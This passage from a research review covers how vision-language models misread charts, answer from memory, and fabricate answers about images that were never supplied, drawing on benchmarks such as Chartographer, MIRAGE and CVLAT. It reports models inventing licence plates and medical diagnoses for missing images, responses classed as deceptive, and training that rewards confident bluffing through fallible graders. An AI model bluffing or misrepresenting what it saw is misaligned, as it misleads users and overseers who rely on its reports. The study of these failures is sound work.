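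A training experiment by Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *ChartProbe*, fits this account. They trained three open models on simple skills, such as comparing bars and matching them to labels. Scores on multi-step chart questions rose in nearly every case, although the training contained no such questions. Because the training left the vision encoders unchanged, the models must have made better use of what the encoders already supplied. Some of the gain may instead come from learning the expected answer format, because the scoring compared wording and penalised long answers. Zhang and colleagues also trace many apparent reasoning errors to earlier steps. They found that accuracy already falls when models move from reading a legend to matching its entries to the marks.

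Misreading alone doesn't explain some other results. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models used passages differently when they were supplied as images rather than ordinary text, even though the models could transcribe the images almost perfectly. Li and colleagues point out that a weak visual signal also can't explain why models sometimes follow a picture after being told to ignore it.

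### Changing the data behind a chart

The experiments so far show that models misread charts, but not whether memory then supplies the answer. Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Chartographer* (May 2026) by changing the data in existing charts. They took questions from ChartQA (ordinary charts from the web), CharXiv (figures from scientific papers) and ChartMuseum (which includes maps, timelines and infographics).

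GPT-5.2 converted each chart into a data file and a program that draws it. It then compared the redrawn chart with the original and revised the code up to five times, and people reviewed the difficult cases. For each chart that passed, a second program generated new data with different values, rankings or trends, and a third computed the new answers.

This produced 440 questions about 321 charts, each with an original chart, a redrawn chart with the same data and ten altered ones. The researchers tested nine proprietary models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and six open ones. They showed each model one chart at a time so that it could not copy an earlier answer.

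The charts redrawn with unchanged data are the control, since accuracy would fall on these too if redrawing made charts harder to read. On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models averaged 56.7% on the originals, 57.1% on the charts redrawn with unchanged data and 44.7% on those with altered data, so the change in data caused the drop. A human check found that all 142 ChartMuseum questions remained answerable after redrawing and that 138 were about as hard as before. On CharXiv, models did somewhat better on the redrawn charts with unchanged data, perhaps because these were cleaner.

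The researchers then looked only at questions a model had answered correctly on the original chart, and sorted its answers to the altered versions. They counted a wrong answer as stale if it repeated the original answer, and as otherwise wrong if it didn't.

| Source of charts | Models | Correct | Stale | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
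| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

In every row, answers that are wrong in some other way outnumber stale ones, which suggests that models misread charts more often than they repeat remembered answers. One question was about when a metals price index peaked. The altered chart moved the peak from May 2024 to December 2024, but its axis had no printed label for December. GPT-5.4 worked out the month, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the gap from the chart rather than from memory, both answering November, the nearest label.

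Some correct answers to the original charts were lucky, which inflates the drop. The study's counts allow a rough correction. Across all fifteen models, about 22% of the ChartMuseum questions that a model had answered correctly were answered incorrectly when the chart was redrawn with the same data, compared with about 49% when the data changed. A good part of the failures therefore reflects unstable answers rather than new data. In a separate check on five GPT models, 67% of the initial failures recurred in two further runs.

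Some stale answers will also arise by chance, and not only on yes-or-no questions. If a model misreads a chart with five candidate answers and picks one of the four wrong ones at random, it will pick the old answer a quarter of the time. Among the proprietary models' errors on ChartMuseum, 22% were stale. That is no more than chance would give on such a question, although many real questions ask for a number and have far more possible wrong answers. The count of stale answers can also be too low, because some altered charts leave the correct answer unchanged, and a model that repeats its old answer to one of these is marked correct.

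In VLMBias, by contrast, about nine in ten mistakes on altered images were the usual answer. A likely reason is that the number of legs a puma has is common knowledge, whereas few charts concern a fact that would have appeared often in training data. Chartographer mixes familiar and obscure subjects, so it can't show how often models answer from memory when they have relevant facts to recall.

### Why printed text helps

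Models handled altered data best when they could find the answer in printed text. ChartMuseum labels each question by what it requires: text on the chart, visual marks, either, or a combination of both. On questions they had answered correctly with the original chart, the proprietary models averaged 78.7% on altered charts for text questions and 46.0% for visual ones. The open models averaged 48.2% and 33.1%.

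This is probably because a printed value changes along with the data, so the same procedure still works. One example used a chart of parliamentary seats with party names and seat numbers printed on it. When the correct total changed from 47 to 72, all the models shown updated their answers, since they only had to find the new numbers and do a simple calculation. For a visual question, a model has to compare lengths or trace a line again, and the new chart may need steps that the old one didn't, as with the unlabelled December.

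This pattern supports the misreading view, though the comparison uses different questions rather than two forms of the same question. *ChartMuseum* (2025) had already found that the best proprietary models relied too much on textual reasoning on questions that needed visual reasoning. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Garre and colleagues report a best ChartMuseum score of 86% by July 2026, whereas the best model in Chartographer scored 73% on its sample of the original questions.

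### Do stale answers come from memory?

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memory in the models' explanations of their answers. They took every stale answer on ChartMuseum from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an equal number of each model's other wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each explanation with the one the same model gave for the original chart, and scored from 0 to 100 how much the new explanation reused specific claims about the original chart.

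| Model | Stale answers | Otherwise wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 65.7 |

In one case, a chart showed the ages at which people take up and give up various activities, and the question asked which "time waster" lasted longest. Watching television was the original answer, but the new data made a different answer correct. All three models still chose television. GPT-5.4 justified this choice in almost the same words both times, writing that television began in early childhood and lasted longer than video games or concerts.

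The researchers consider this consistent with memorisation of the original chart, but warn that it isn't proof. The same pattern could come from misreading, random variation or an altered chart that is harder to read. In the television example, the two charts had a similar overall shape, and their bars had no marked endpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also changed some details, putting the start of television at age 1 to 2 for the original chart and 3 to 4 for the altered one. It seems to have used the altered chart but still reached the same conclusion.

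The comparison also tends to give stale answers high scores. Two explanations that both conclude "television" will share the claim that television lasts longest, however the model reached that conclusion. A fairer baseline would use altered charts on which the old answer is still correct, because a model that reads those charts properly will also repeat its conclusion.

Chartographer also provides little evidence about figures that are hard to read. The researchers excluded charts they could not reconstruct reliably, including any with ambiguous labels or hidden values, and kept 440 of the 462 questions they had sampled. The excluded charts were mostly very dense or unusual in design. A chart that draws Spain and Portugal in two nearly identical blues would be a poor fit for this method, which requires computing a single correct answer. The study therefore doesn't test ambiguous charts, where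 prior knowledge would be most useful for filling a gap.

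## The view that training rewards answering over admitting a gap

A model that can't read part of a chart could tell the user that the chart doesn't settle the question, instead of filling the gap from prior knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models often fail to do this by comparing them to students in an exam that gives no marks for blank answers and takes none off for wrong ones, so bluffing can only help a student's score. They argue that developers tune models to do well on tests scored the same way, so the models learn to bluff.

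This explanation predicts that models will answer even when there is no figure to read, and that how often they do so will depend on what their training and instructions favour, even if their knowledge and chart-reading ability stay the same. It doesn't require the model to misread anything or to have especially strong prior knowledge.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model can't read a chart and has a 20% chance of guessing the right answer. Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess earns 0.2 points on average. Kalai and colleagues show that under this kind of scoring abstention is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Any answer with some chance of being right has a higher average score than abstaining.

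They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

With a penalty of 3, the guess above earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should abstain. Answering pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues start from the confidence threshold *t* and derive the penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*). (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

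Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without images, show how much the scoring matters. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

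Judged only on accuracy, o4-mini looks slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models still differed widely in how often they guess on text questions.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and they suspect that "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer with an invented detail.

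These tests are separate from the rewards that developers use in training, and Kalai and colleagues don't retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it guesses less. But OpenAI describes a similar mechanism in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader is fallible, a model can learn to sound confident even when it expresses doubt in its reasoning, because a successful bluff earns a high reward.

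The same scoring also rewards answers from memory. The French electricity chart has no legend entry for nuclear power, but a model might be 80% sure of its answer from what it knows about France. Answering would then earn 0.8 points on average under plain accuracy, and still earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points with the three-point penalty for wrong answers. The penalty discourages wild guesses but not confident recall, because the score depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the chart supports it.

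Training on charts that agree with the facts would have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that models can often answer questions about familiar subjects without seeing the chart, and rewarding correct answers would reinforce recall in all those cases.

Kalai and colleagues trace the false answers to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala said that developers could in principle reduce such errors to zero.

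### Asking about a chart that isn't there

Missing-image tests are a good way to test this view, because the model has no figure to misread and no visual evidence for prior knowledge to override. OpenAI ran such a test by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about figures in scientific papers. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when an input was missing.

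The next models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, reports how often the models tried to answer CharXiv questions without the images. OpenAI separated prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
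| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% for gpt-5-thinking, because an attempted answer isn't necessarily a deceptive one. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to GPT-5.2 following the required format when that conflicted with abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose by 20 points on lenient prompts. A strict format also doesn't always make a model answer, since it made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

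The results for GPT-5.2 support the idea that models answer because training and instructions favour answering. The image was absent in both conditions, yet the results differed by 35 points between the two prompt wordings. Training may be rewarding models for following instructions, though, rather than for lucky guesses. Developers often need a strict format because a program will read the output, and the program can't distinguish an invented integer from a real one.

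By contrast, OpenAI estimates that deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% of responses with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. A low overall rate therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour when a chart is missing.

Evidence about OpenAI's later models is less direct. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations the model asks for context much less often than GPT-5.2, and is worse at doing so when information may be missing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5, but excludes conversations that include images. The vision tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover requests that the model should refuse, not cases where an image is missing. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

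### Describing images that nobody sent

*MIRAGE*, from March 2026, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its Phantom-0 test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams and satellite images. The researchers sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number, BYR 3342.

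GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and the researchers counted a response that did neither as a mirage. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones. The method may overcount slightly, because a response that declined to give a medical opinion without mentioning the image would also count as a mirage.

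The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. With a common test instruction added, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question produced similar rates there. Both additions suggest that an image exists, so the models may have been accepting what the prompt implied rather than trying harder to give an answer.

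The invented details also varied between models. Asked about a microscope slide that was missing, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 heart muscle. Asked to name the object in a missing astronomy picture, Gemini-3-Pro answered Mars, GPT-4.1 Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon. The models had no specific fact to recall, so they gave typical examples, much as someone might guess that a bakery sells most on Saturdays.

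A typical example can be harmful. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and told it that an image was attached when none was. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered "normal" results and responses without a diagnosis combined, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common. This may be because people tend to ask about medical images when something is wrong, so the training data would contain many more images of disease than a healthy population would produce.

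### High scores without the picture

If a model can find the right answer in the wording of a question, rewarding right answers does little to train it to use the image. *MIRAGE* tested this by giving four leading models questions from six established tests with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The percentages below show accuracy without images and are calculated from the study's counts for three of the models on three of the tests.

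| Test | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% |
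| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |

Random choice would give 25% on the first test, which has four options per question, and 20% on the other two, which have five. All three models did much better than that without the images. But for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, adding the images raised accuracy by 36.7 points from 32.1%, which contradicts the claim in the study's summary that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro also had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them on all three tests, so a model can improve on such tests by making more use of the images.

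The prompts for all three tests told the models to select exactly one answer. Since the models were not allowed to abstain, these results show how well they can guess but not whether they would choose to.

The researchers also trained a small text-only version of Qwen-2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

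This model was trained on the test's own training questions, so its score mostly shows that the answers can be guessed from the questions. It is weak evidence of how much other models rely on X-rays. But it shows that training on correct answers can teach a model to explain images it has never seen, as the reward view requires.

A further experiment fits the scoring argument less well. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, either without mentioning that the image was missing or by saying that it had been removed and asking for a best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when it was told about the removal and asked to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 under that condition, better in five and equally well in two.

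*MIRAGE* suggests that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while one that assumes an image is present also uses hidden patterns in how people write test questions. A model that bluffs only to raise its score should do no worse when invited to guess. Habit may be a better explanation, because image questions in training come with an image and an expected answer, and GPT-5.1 may do best when a prompt resembles those examples. However, the result comes from only one model, and the prompt that told it to guess also asked for a reason, which could have affected its answers.

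In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer when they see only part of an image. They gave seven open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether a picture contains some object. Accuracy was 94% to 98% with the full picture, 76% to 81% with three-quarters of it blacked out, and 50% to 57%, about chance, with no picture. So the models do need the picture for this test, but a quarter of it is enough for them to score well above chance.

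Next, they blacked out only the object in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was there in 90% of cases, down from 96%. That is somewhat reasonable, since the black patch keeps the object's outline. When they covered a rectangle around the object instead, the figure fell to 74%. They also replaced the object with an unrelated one, and six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

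Lan and colleagues found that hiding the object shrank the gap between the models' log probabilities for "yes" and "no", even where the answer stayed the same. The models had become less confident, but a yes-or-no answer can't show that.

### Deception or error?

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. Under this definition, a response is deceptive if the model writes in its reasoning that no chart is attached and that 12 would be a typical value, then tells the user, "The chart shows 12." If the reasoning instead describes the axes and lines of a chart that doesn't exist, the reply matches the reasoning and looks more like an error. Even then, the reply could misrepresent the model's actions by implying that it had read a chart.

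An answer can count as a mirage regardless of the model's reasoning, even if the answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a correct guess about a missing chart would be a mirage but not a hallucination.

*MIRAGE* found that the models' reasoning often described the missing images in detail, with no noticeable difference from descriptions of real ones. This suggests that many of the answers were mistakes rather than lies, although written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to an answer. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 don't settle the question either, because they count attempted answers. A model that replies "12" when told to give an integer neither claims to have seen a chart nor admits that the chart was missing. The 88.8% is therefore better read as a rate of unsupported answers than as a rate of lies.

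### Is a missing image too easy to notice?

A missing chart should be easy for a model to notice, because the model only has to check whether it received an image. A partly legible chart should be harder, because the model has to work out which parts it can't read and whether the question depends on them. A model could therefore do well on missing-image tests and still invent a value for a line that it can't match to the legend.

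OpenAI's results for GPT-5 fit this objection. gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses to missing CharXiv images far less often than o3 did, but it improved much less on AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified and unanswerable questions. It abstained in 53% of the cases that called for it, compared with 44% for o3.

But an absent image isn't always the easier case. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option to the yes-or-no questions and recorded how often each model chose it:

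| Model | Full picture | Three-quarters blacked out | Heavy noise | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |

The other three models almost never chose "unknown". Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B usually chose it when noise had ruined the picture, but never when there was no picture. A general habit of guessing can't explain that difference, because it would have made them guess about the noisy pictures too. They may have learned to recognise a bad picture but not a missing one, perhaps because training rarely includes questions about pictures without the picture.

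A chart with one unreadable legend entry is more like the pictures with black areas, because most of it is still legible. The two models rarely chose "unknown" for those pictures, but they could correctly answer about 80% of the ordinary yes-or-no questions about the pictures, so abstaining would often have been a mistake. To test whether the models abstain when they should, researchers would need to look separately at the questions whose evidence lay under the black area.

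## When a chart contradicts known facts, which do models follow?

To test whether a model answers from a remembered fact instead of a chart, researchers need charts on familiar subjects. Two teams studied this in GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and reached opposite conclusions about how much it relied on prior knowledge.

Both started from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which measures how well people read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 charts, most of which show real data, such as oil prices in 2015 or internet speeds in Asia.

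### Two verdicts on GPT-4V

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, Bendeck and Stasko (2024) gave GPT-4V the original test. After a penalty for wrong answers, it scored 19.67, at about the 16th percentile of people, who averaged 28.82. To check whether prior knowledge had helped, they wrote 53 matching questions about 12 new charts made from artificial data. GPT-4V did about as well on these and struggled with the same kinds of question, so they found "little evidence" that it had benefited from prior knowledge.

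In *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) kept VLAT's subjects but randomised the data, making sure that the right answer always differed from the original one (later papers call this version reVLAT). They asked GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision each question 120 times. Each model beat random guessing on only about half of the questions, and some scores were far below chance. One question asked which Asian country had the fastest internet. On the original chart, 98% of people had answered correctly. On the randomised chart, GPT-4V was right 0% of the time and Gemini 1%. A model that couldn't read the bars should score near 25%, the rate for random guessing, so something was drawing both models to a wrong answer, and their prior knowledge of internet speeds in Asia is an obvious candidate.

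Hong and colleagues then replaced the names in the charts with labels such as "Country 1" and "Party A". GPT-4V's accuracy on the affected charts rose from 30.9% to 42.0%, and Gemini's from 39.0% to 43.1%. GPT-4V gained most on a chart of approval ratings for political parties, where hiding the party names raised its accuracy from 4% to 37%.

Hong and colleagues also asked the questions without the charts. Having the chart significantly improved GPT-4V's answers for only 18 of 49 combinations of chart and task, and Gemini's for 20. They conclude that the models mostly answered from prior knowledge. But the models may also have gained little from the charts because they couldn't read them, and the comparison is imperfect because related text-only models answered the questions without charts.

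Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V did better in Bendeck and Stasko's study than in theirs because it already knew VLAT's published answers. That doesn't explain why it did equally well on artificial data. The prompts may matter more. Bendeck and Stasko let GPT-4V skip questions and told it to answer only from the chart, although they saw no major difference when they added the instruction to use only the chart. Hong and colleagues told it to guess when unsure. They also made the familiar answer wrong every time, whereas artificial data doesn't necessarily contradict anything a model knows.

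### Why randomised data can't settle the question

Lee and colleagues point out that filling a chart with random numbers doesn't guarantee that it will contradict known facts. One reVLAT chart plots the heights and weights of 85 men, and a model has no prior knowledge of these men. Even when the subject is familiar, the real-world answer may not be among the options. So a wrong answer on reVLAT could come from recall or from misreading the chart.

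Even a score far below chance doesn't prove that a model answered from memory, because it can misread a chart the same way every time. For example, a model will be consistently wrong if it reads the value at the top of a stacked bar segment instead of the segment's own height. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score that could have either cause. On a new set of altered VLAT charts, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 0% of the questions about reading a value from a stacked bar chart correctly, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 95% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%.

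Their June 2026 study also shows how much models have improved since GPT-4V. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.9% of all the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. Each beat the general public's scores on at least 40 of the 53 questions.

Also in June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested fifteen models on both VLAT and reVLAT. The models had to reply with a letter and could choose "Omit" if unsure.

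| Model | VLAT | reVLAT | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 93.3% | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9% | 88.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 79.6% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 66.2% | 13.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77.3% | 69.7% | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.1% | 67.6% | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.8% | 63.6% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.0% | 54.5% | 12.5 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 60.6% | 49.6% | 11.0 |
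| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.0% | 51.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.4% | 63.8% | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.2% | 38.8% | 14.4 |
| Llama4-Scout | 48.5% | 40.3% | 8.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | 44.4% | 33.5% | 10.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 37.9% | 37.7% | 0.2 |

Eight of the fifteen models beat the human average on VLAT, which Lee and colleagues give as 65.5%. Fourteen scored lower on reVLAT than on VLAT, and the average drop was about 8 points. Some of that drop probably reflects prior knowledge, which can help on VLAT and hurt on reVLAT. But the size of a model's drop is a poor predictor of whether it will follow the chart or the fact when they conflict. Grok-4.20's score barely fell, yet it had the strongest preference for remembered facts of all the models.

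### A test that offers both answers

Lee and colleagues measured that preference with CVLAT. They replaced VLAT's data with data on subjects most models should know about, such as economic indicators, political demographics and natural phenomena, and then altered the values to contradict the facts. They dropped the questions about spotting outliers and clusters, which depend little on knowledge of the subject, leaving 48 questions.

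Every question offers one answer that matches the chart, one that matches real-world facts, and "Omit". The longer questions add distractors that match neither. Because the order of the options can affect a model's choice, each model answered every question in 120 orderings, for a total of 5,760 answers per model.

A model might answer with the known fact because it can't read the chart, or follow the chart because it doesn't know the fact. One control tests reading by replacing the names in the chart with placeholders, and the other tests knowledge by asking the question without the chart.

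The scoring first corrects for lucky guesses. If *S* is the share of responses that chose the answer of interest, *W* the share that chose a distractor, and *D* the number of distractors, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(0,\; S - \frac{W}{D}\right)$$

Applied to the altered chart, this gives a score *V* for the chart's answer and a score *F* for the fact. Applied to the controls, it gives *V*<sub>anon</sub> for reading the anonymised chart and *F*<sub>Q</sub> for knowing the fact without a chart. Lee and colleagues then divide each score by the matching ability and compare the two results:

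$$VF = \frac{V}{V_{\text{anon}}} \qquad FA = \frac{F}{F_Q} \qquad \text{index} = \frac{VF - FA}{VF + FA}$$

*VF* is the visual score and *FA* is the factual score. The reliance index runs from −1, for a model that always follows the fact, to +1, for one that always follows the chart. Each denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

In an invented example, a chart of four planets gives Mars the biggest bubble. The question is which planet has the largest diameter, and the options are Mars, Jupiter, Earth, Venus and "Omit". A model chooses Mars 30% of the time, Jupiter 60%, and Earth or Venus 10% combined. Subtracting the average rate for the two distractors, Earth and Venus, gives *V* = 0.30 − 0.10/2 = 0.25 and *F* = 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55.

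On the anonymised chart, the model picks the biggest bubble 62.5% of the time and one of the other three 37.5% of the time, so *V*<sub>anon</sub> is 0.625 − 0.375/3 = 0.5. Without a chart, it always answers Jupiter, so *F*<sub>Q</sub> is 1. The visual score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the factual score is 0.55/1 = 0.55. The index is therefore −0.05/1.05, or about −0.05.

This model answered "Jupiter" twice as often as "Mars", but its index is nearly neutral because the model reads charts badly. If it had picked the biggest bubble every time on the anonymised chart, the same "Jupiter" and "Mars" answers would have given a visual score of 0.25 and an index of −0.375.

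Lee and colleagues calculate the index for each question and then average the results, so it can't be calculated from a model's overall scores. Suppose a model has a visual score of 1 and a factual score of 0 on one question, and scores of 0.2 and 2 on another. (A score can exceed 1 if a model gives an answer more often in the conflict than in the control.) The two indices are +1 and −0.82, which average +0.09. Averaging the scores first gives a visual score of 0.6 and a factual score of 1, for an index of −0.25. In the real data, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher factual score (0.671) than visual score (0.552), yet its index is +0.120.

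### What the fifteen models did

The first two columns of percentages show the controls, and the next two show what the models chose when the chart contradicted the fact. The remaining answers were distractors or "Omit".

| Model | Read the anonymised chart | Knew the fact | Chose the chart's answer | Chose the fact | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94% | 89% | 91% | 6% | +0.892 | +0.77 to +0.98 |
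| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 83% | 79% | 14% | +0.669 | +0.44 to +0.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 75% | 81% | 50% | 37% | +0.325 | +0.04 to +0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 85% | 64% | 31% | +0.310 | +0.05 to +0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 85% | 49% | 38% | +0.247 | −0.01 to +0.50 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82% | 78% | 56% | 31% | +0.208 | −0.07 to +0.47 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 74% | 46% | 38% | +0.172 | −0.11 to +0.45 |
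| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 75% | 49% | 43% | +0.120 | −0.15 to +0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 63% | 33% | 47% | +0.048 | −0.27 to +0.36 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 72% | 85% | 33% | 54% | −0.106 | −0.37 to +0.15 |
| Grok-4.3 | 34% | 64% | 17% | 60% | −0.293 | −0.48 to −0.10 |
| Llama4-Scout | 61% | 77% | 25% | 55% | −0.339 | −0.52 to −0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60% | 63% | 28% | 54% | −0.358 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
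| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 63% | 38% | 51% | −0.496 | −0.72 to −0.25 |
| Grok-4.20 | 36% | 58% | 17% | 58% | −0.594 | −0.78 to −0.37 |

Lee and colleagues describe nine models as favouring the chart and six as favouring facts, based on the sign of the index, but warn that several are near the boundary. The intervals for six of the fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, include zero. Of the other nine, four clearly favour the chart and five clearly favour the fact, so the results don't establish that most models follow the chart.

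The intervals are wide because the test has only 48 questions and a model's preference varies from question to question. Asking each question with its options in 120 orders removes the effect of option order but doesn't add new subjects or charts.

### Override in some models, poor reading in others

The cleanest evidence for override comes from comparing the anonymised and named charts. Both show the same data, but only the names reveal what the familiar answer would be. All fifteen models chose the chart's answer less often when they could see the names. The drop was 3 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for GPT-5.5 and 39 for Llama4-Maverick, which fell from 72% to 33%.

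Poor reading alone can't explain a fall that large. In many cases Llama4-Maverick must have been able to read the chart but still gave another answer, usually the known fact. The same is true of Qwen3-VL-32B, which fell from 73% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 25 points even though its index is clearly positive, so a model that usually follows charts can still often answer from prior knowledge instead.

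The two Grok models, by contrast, picked the right answer on the anonymised charts only about a third of the time, so they had little visual evidence to override. Grok-4.20 chose the known fact 57.8% of the time with the contradictory chart and 57.6% with no chart, so the chart seemed to make almost no difference. This fits the view that models rely on prior knowledge when they can't read a chart. Having to answer immediately may have caused part of the Groks' trouble reading the charts, since both did far better on reVLAT when asked to explain their answers.

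Their indices are also less reliable than the others, because dividing by a small reading score exaggerates small differences. For example, Grok-4.3 has a visual score of 1.07, which would normally mean it followed the chart as often as it could, but it chose the chart's answer only 17% of the time.

A model can have strong prior knowledge and still follow the chart. Gemini-3.1-Pro had prior knowledge of 89% of the facts, the most of any model in the test, but it answered from that knowledge least often (6%).

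Reading charts well isn't enough to stop a model from overriding them with prior knowledge, either. Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite read the anonymised charts about equally well (73% to 75%), but their indices are −0.496, +0.247 and +0.325. Qwen3-VL-32B even knew fewer of the facts than the other two, so something besides reading ability and knowledge must affect which source a model follows. Lee and colleagues suggest differences in training data, human feedback and instruction tuning, but their experiment can't separate the effects of these.

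A model might detect the contradiction, infer that the chart is probably wrong, and choose "Jupiter" for the same reason as the model in the earlier Bayes' rule example. The chosen letter doesn't show whether this happened.

### Equal knowledge, different reliance

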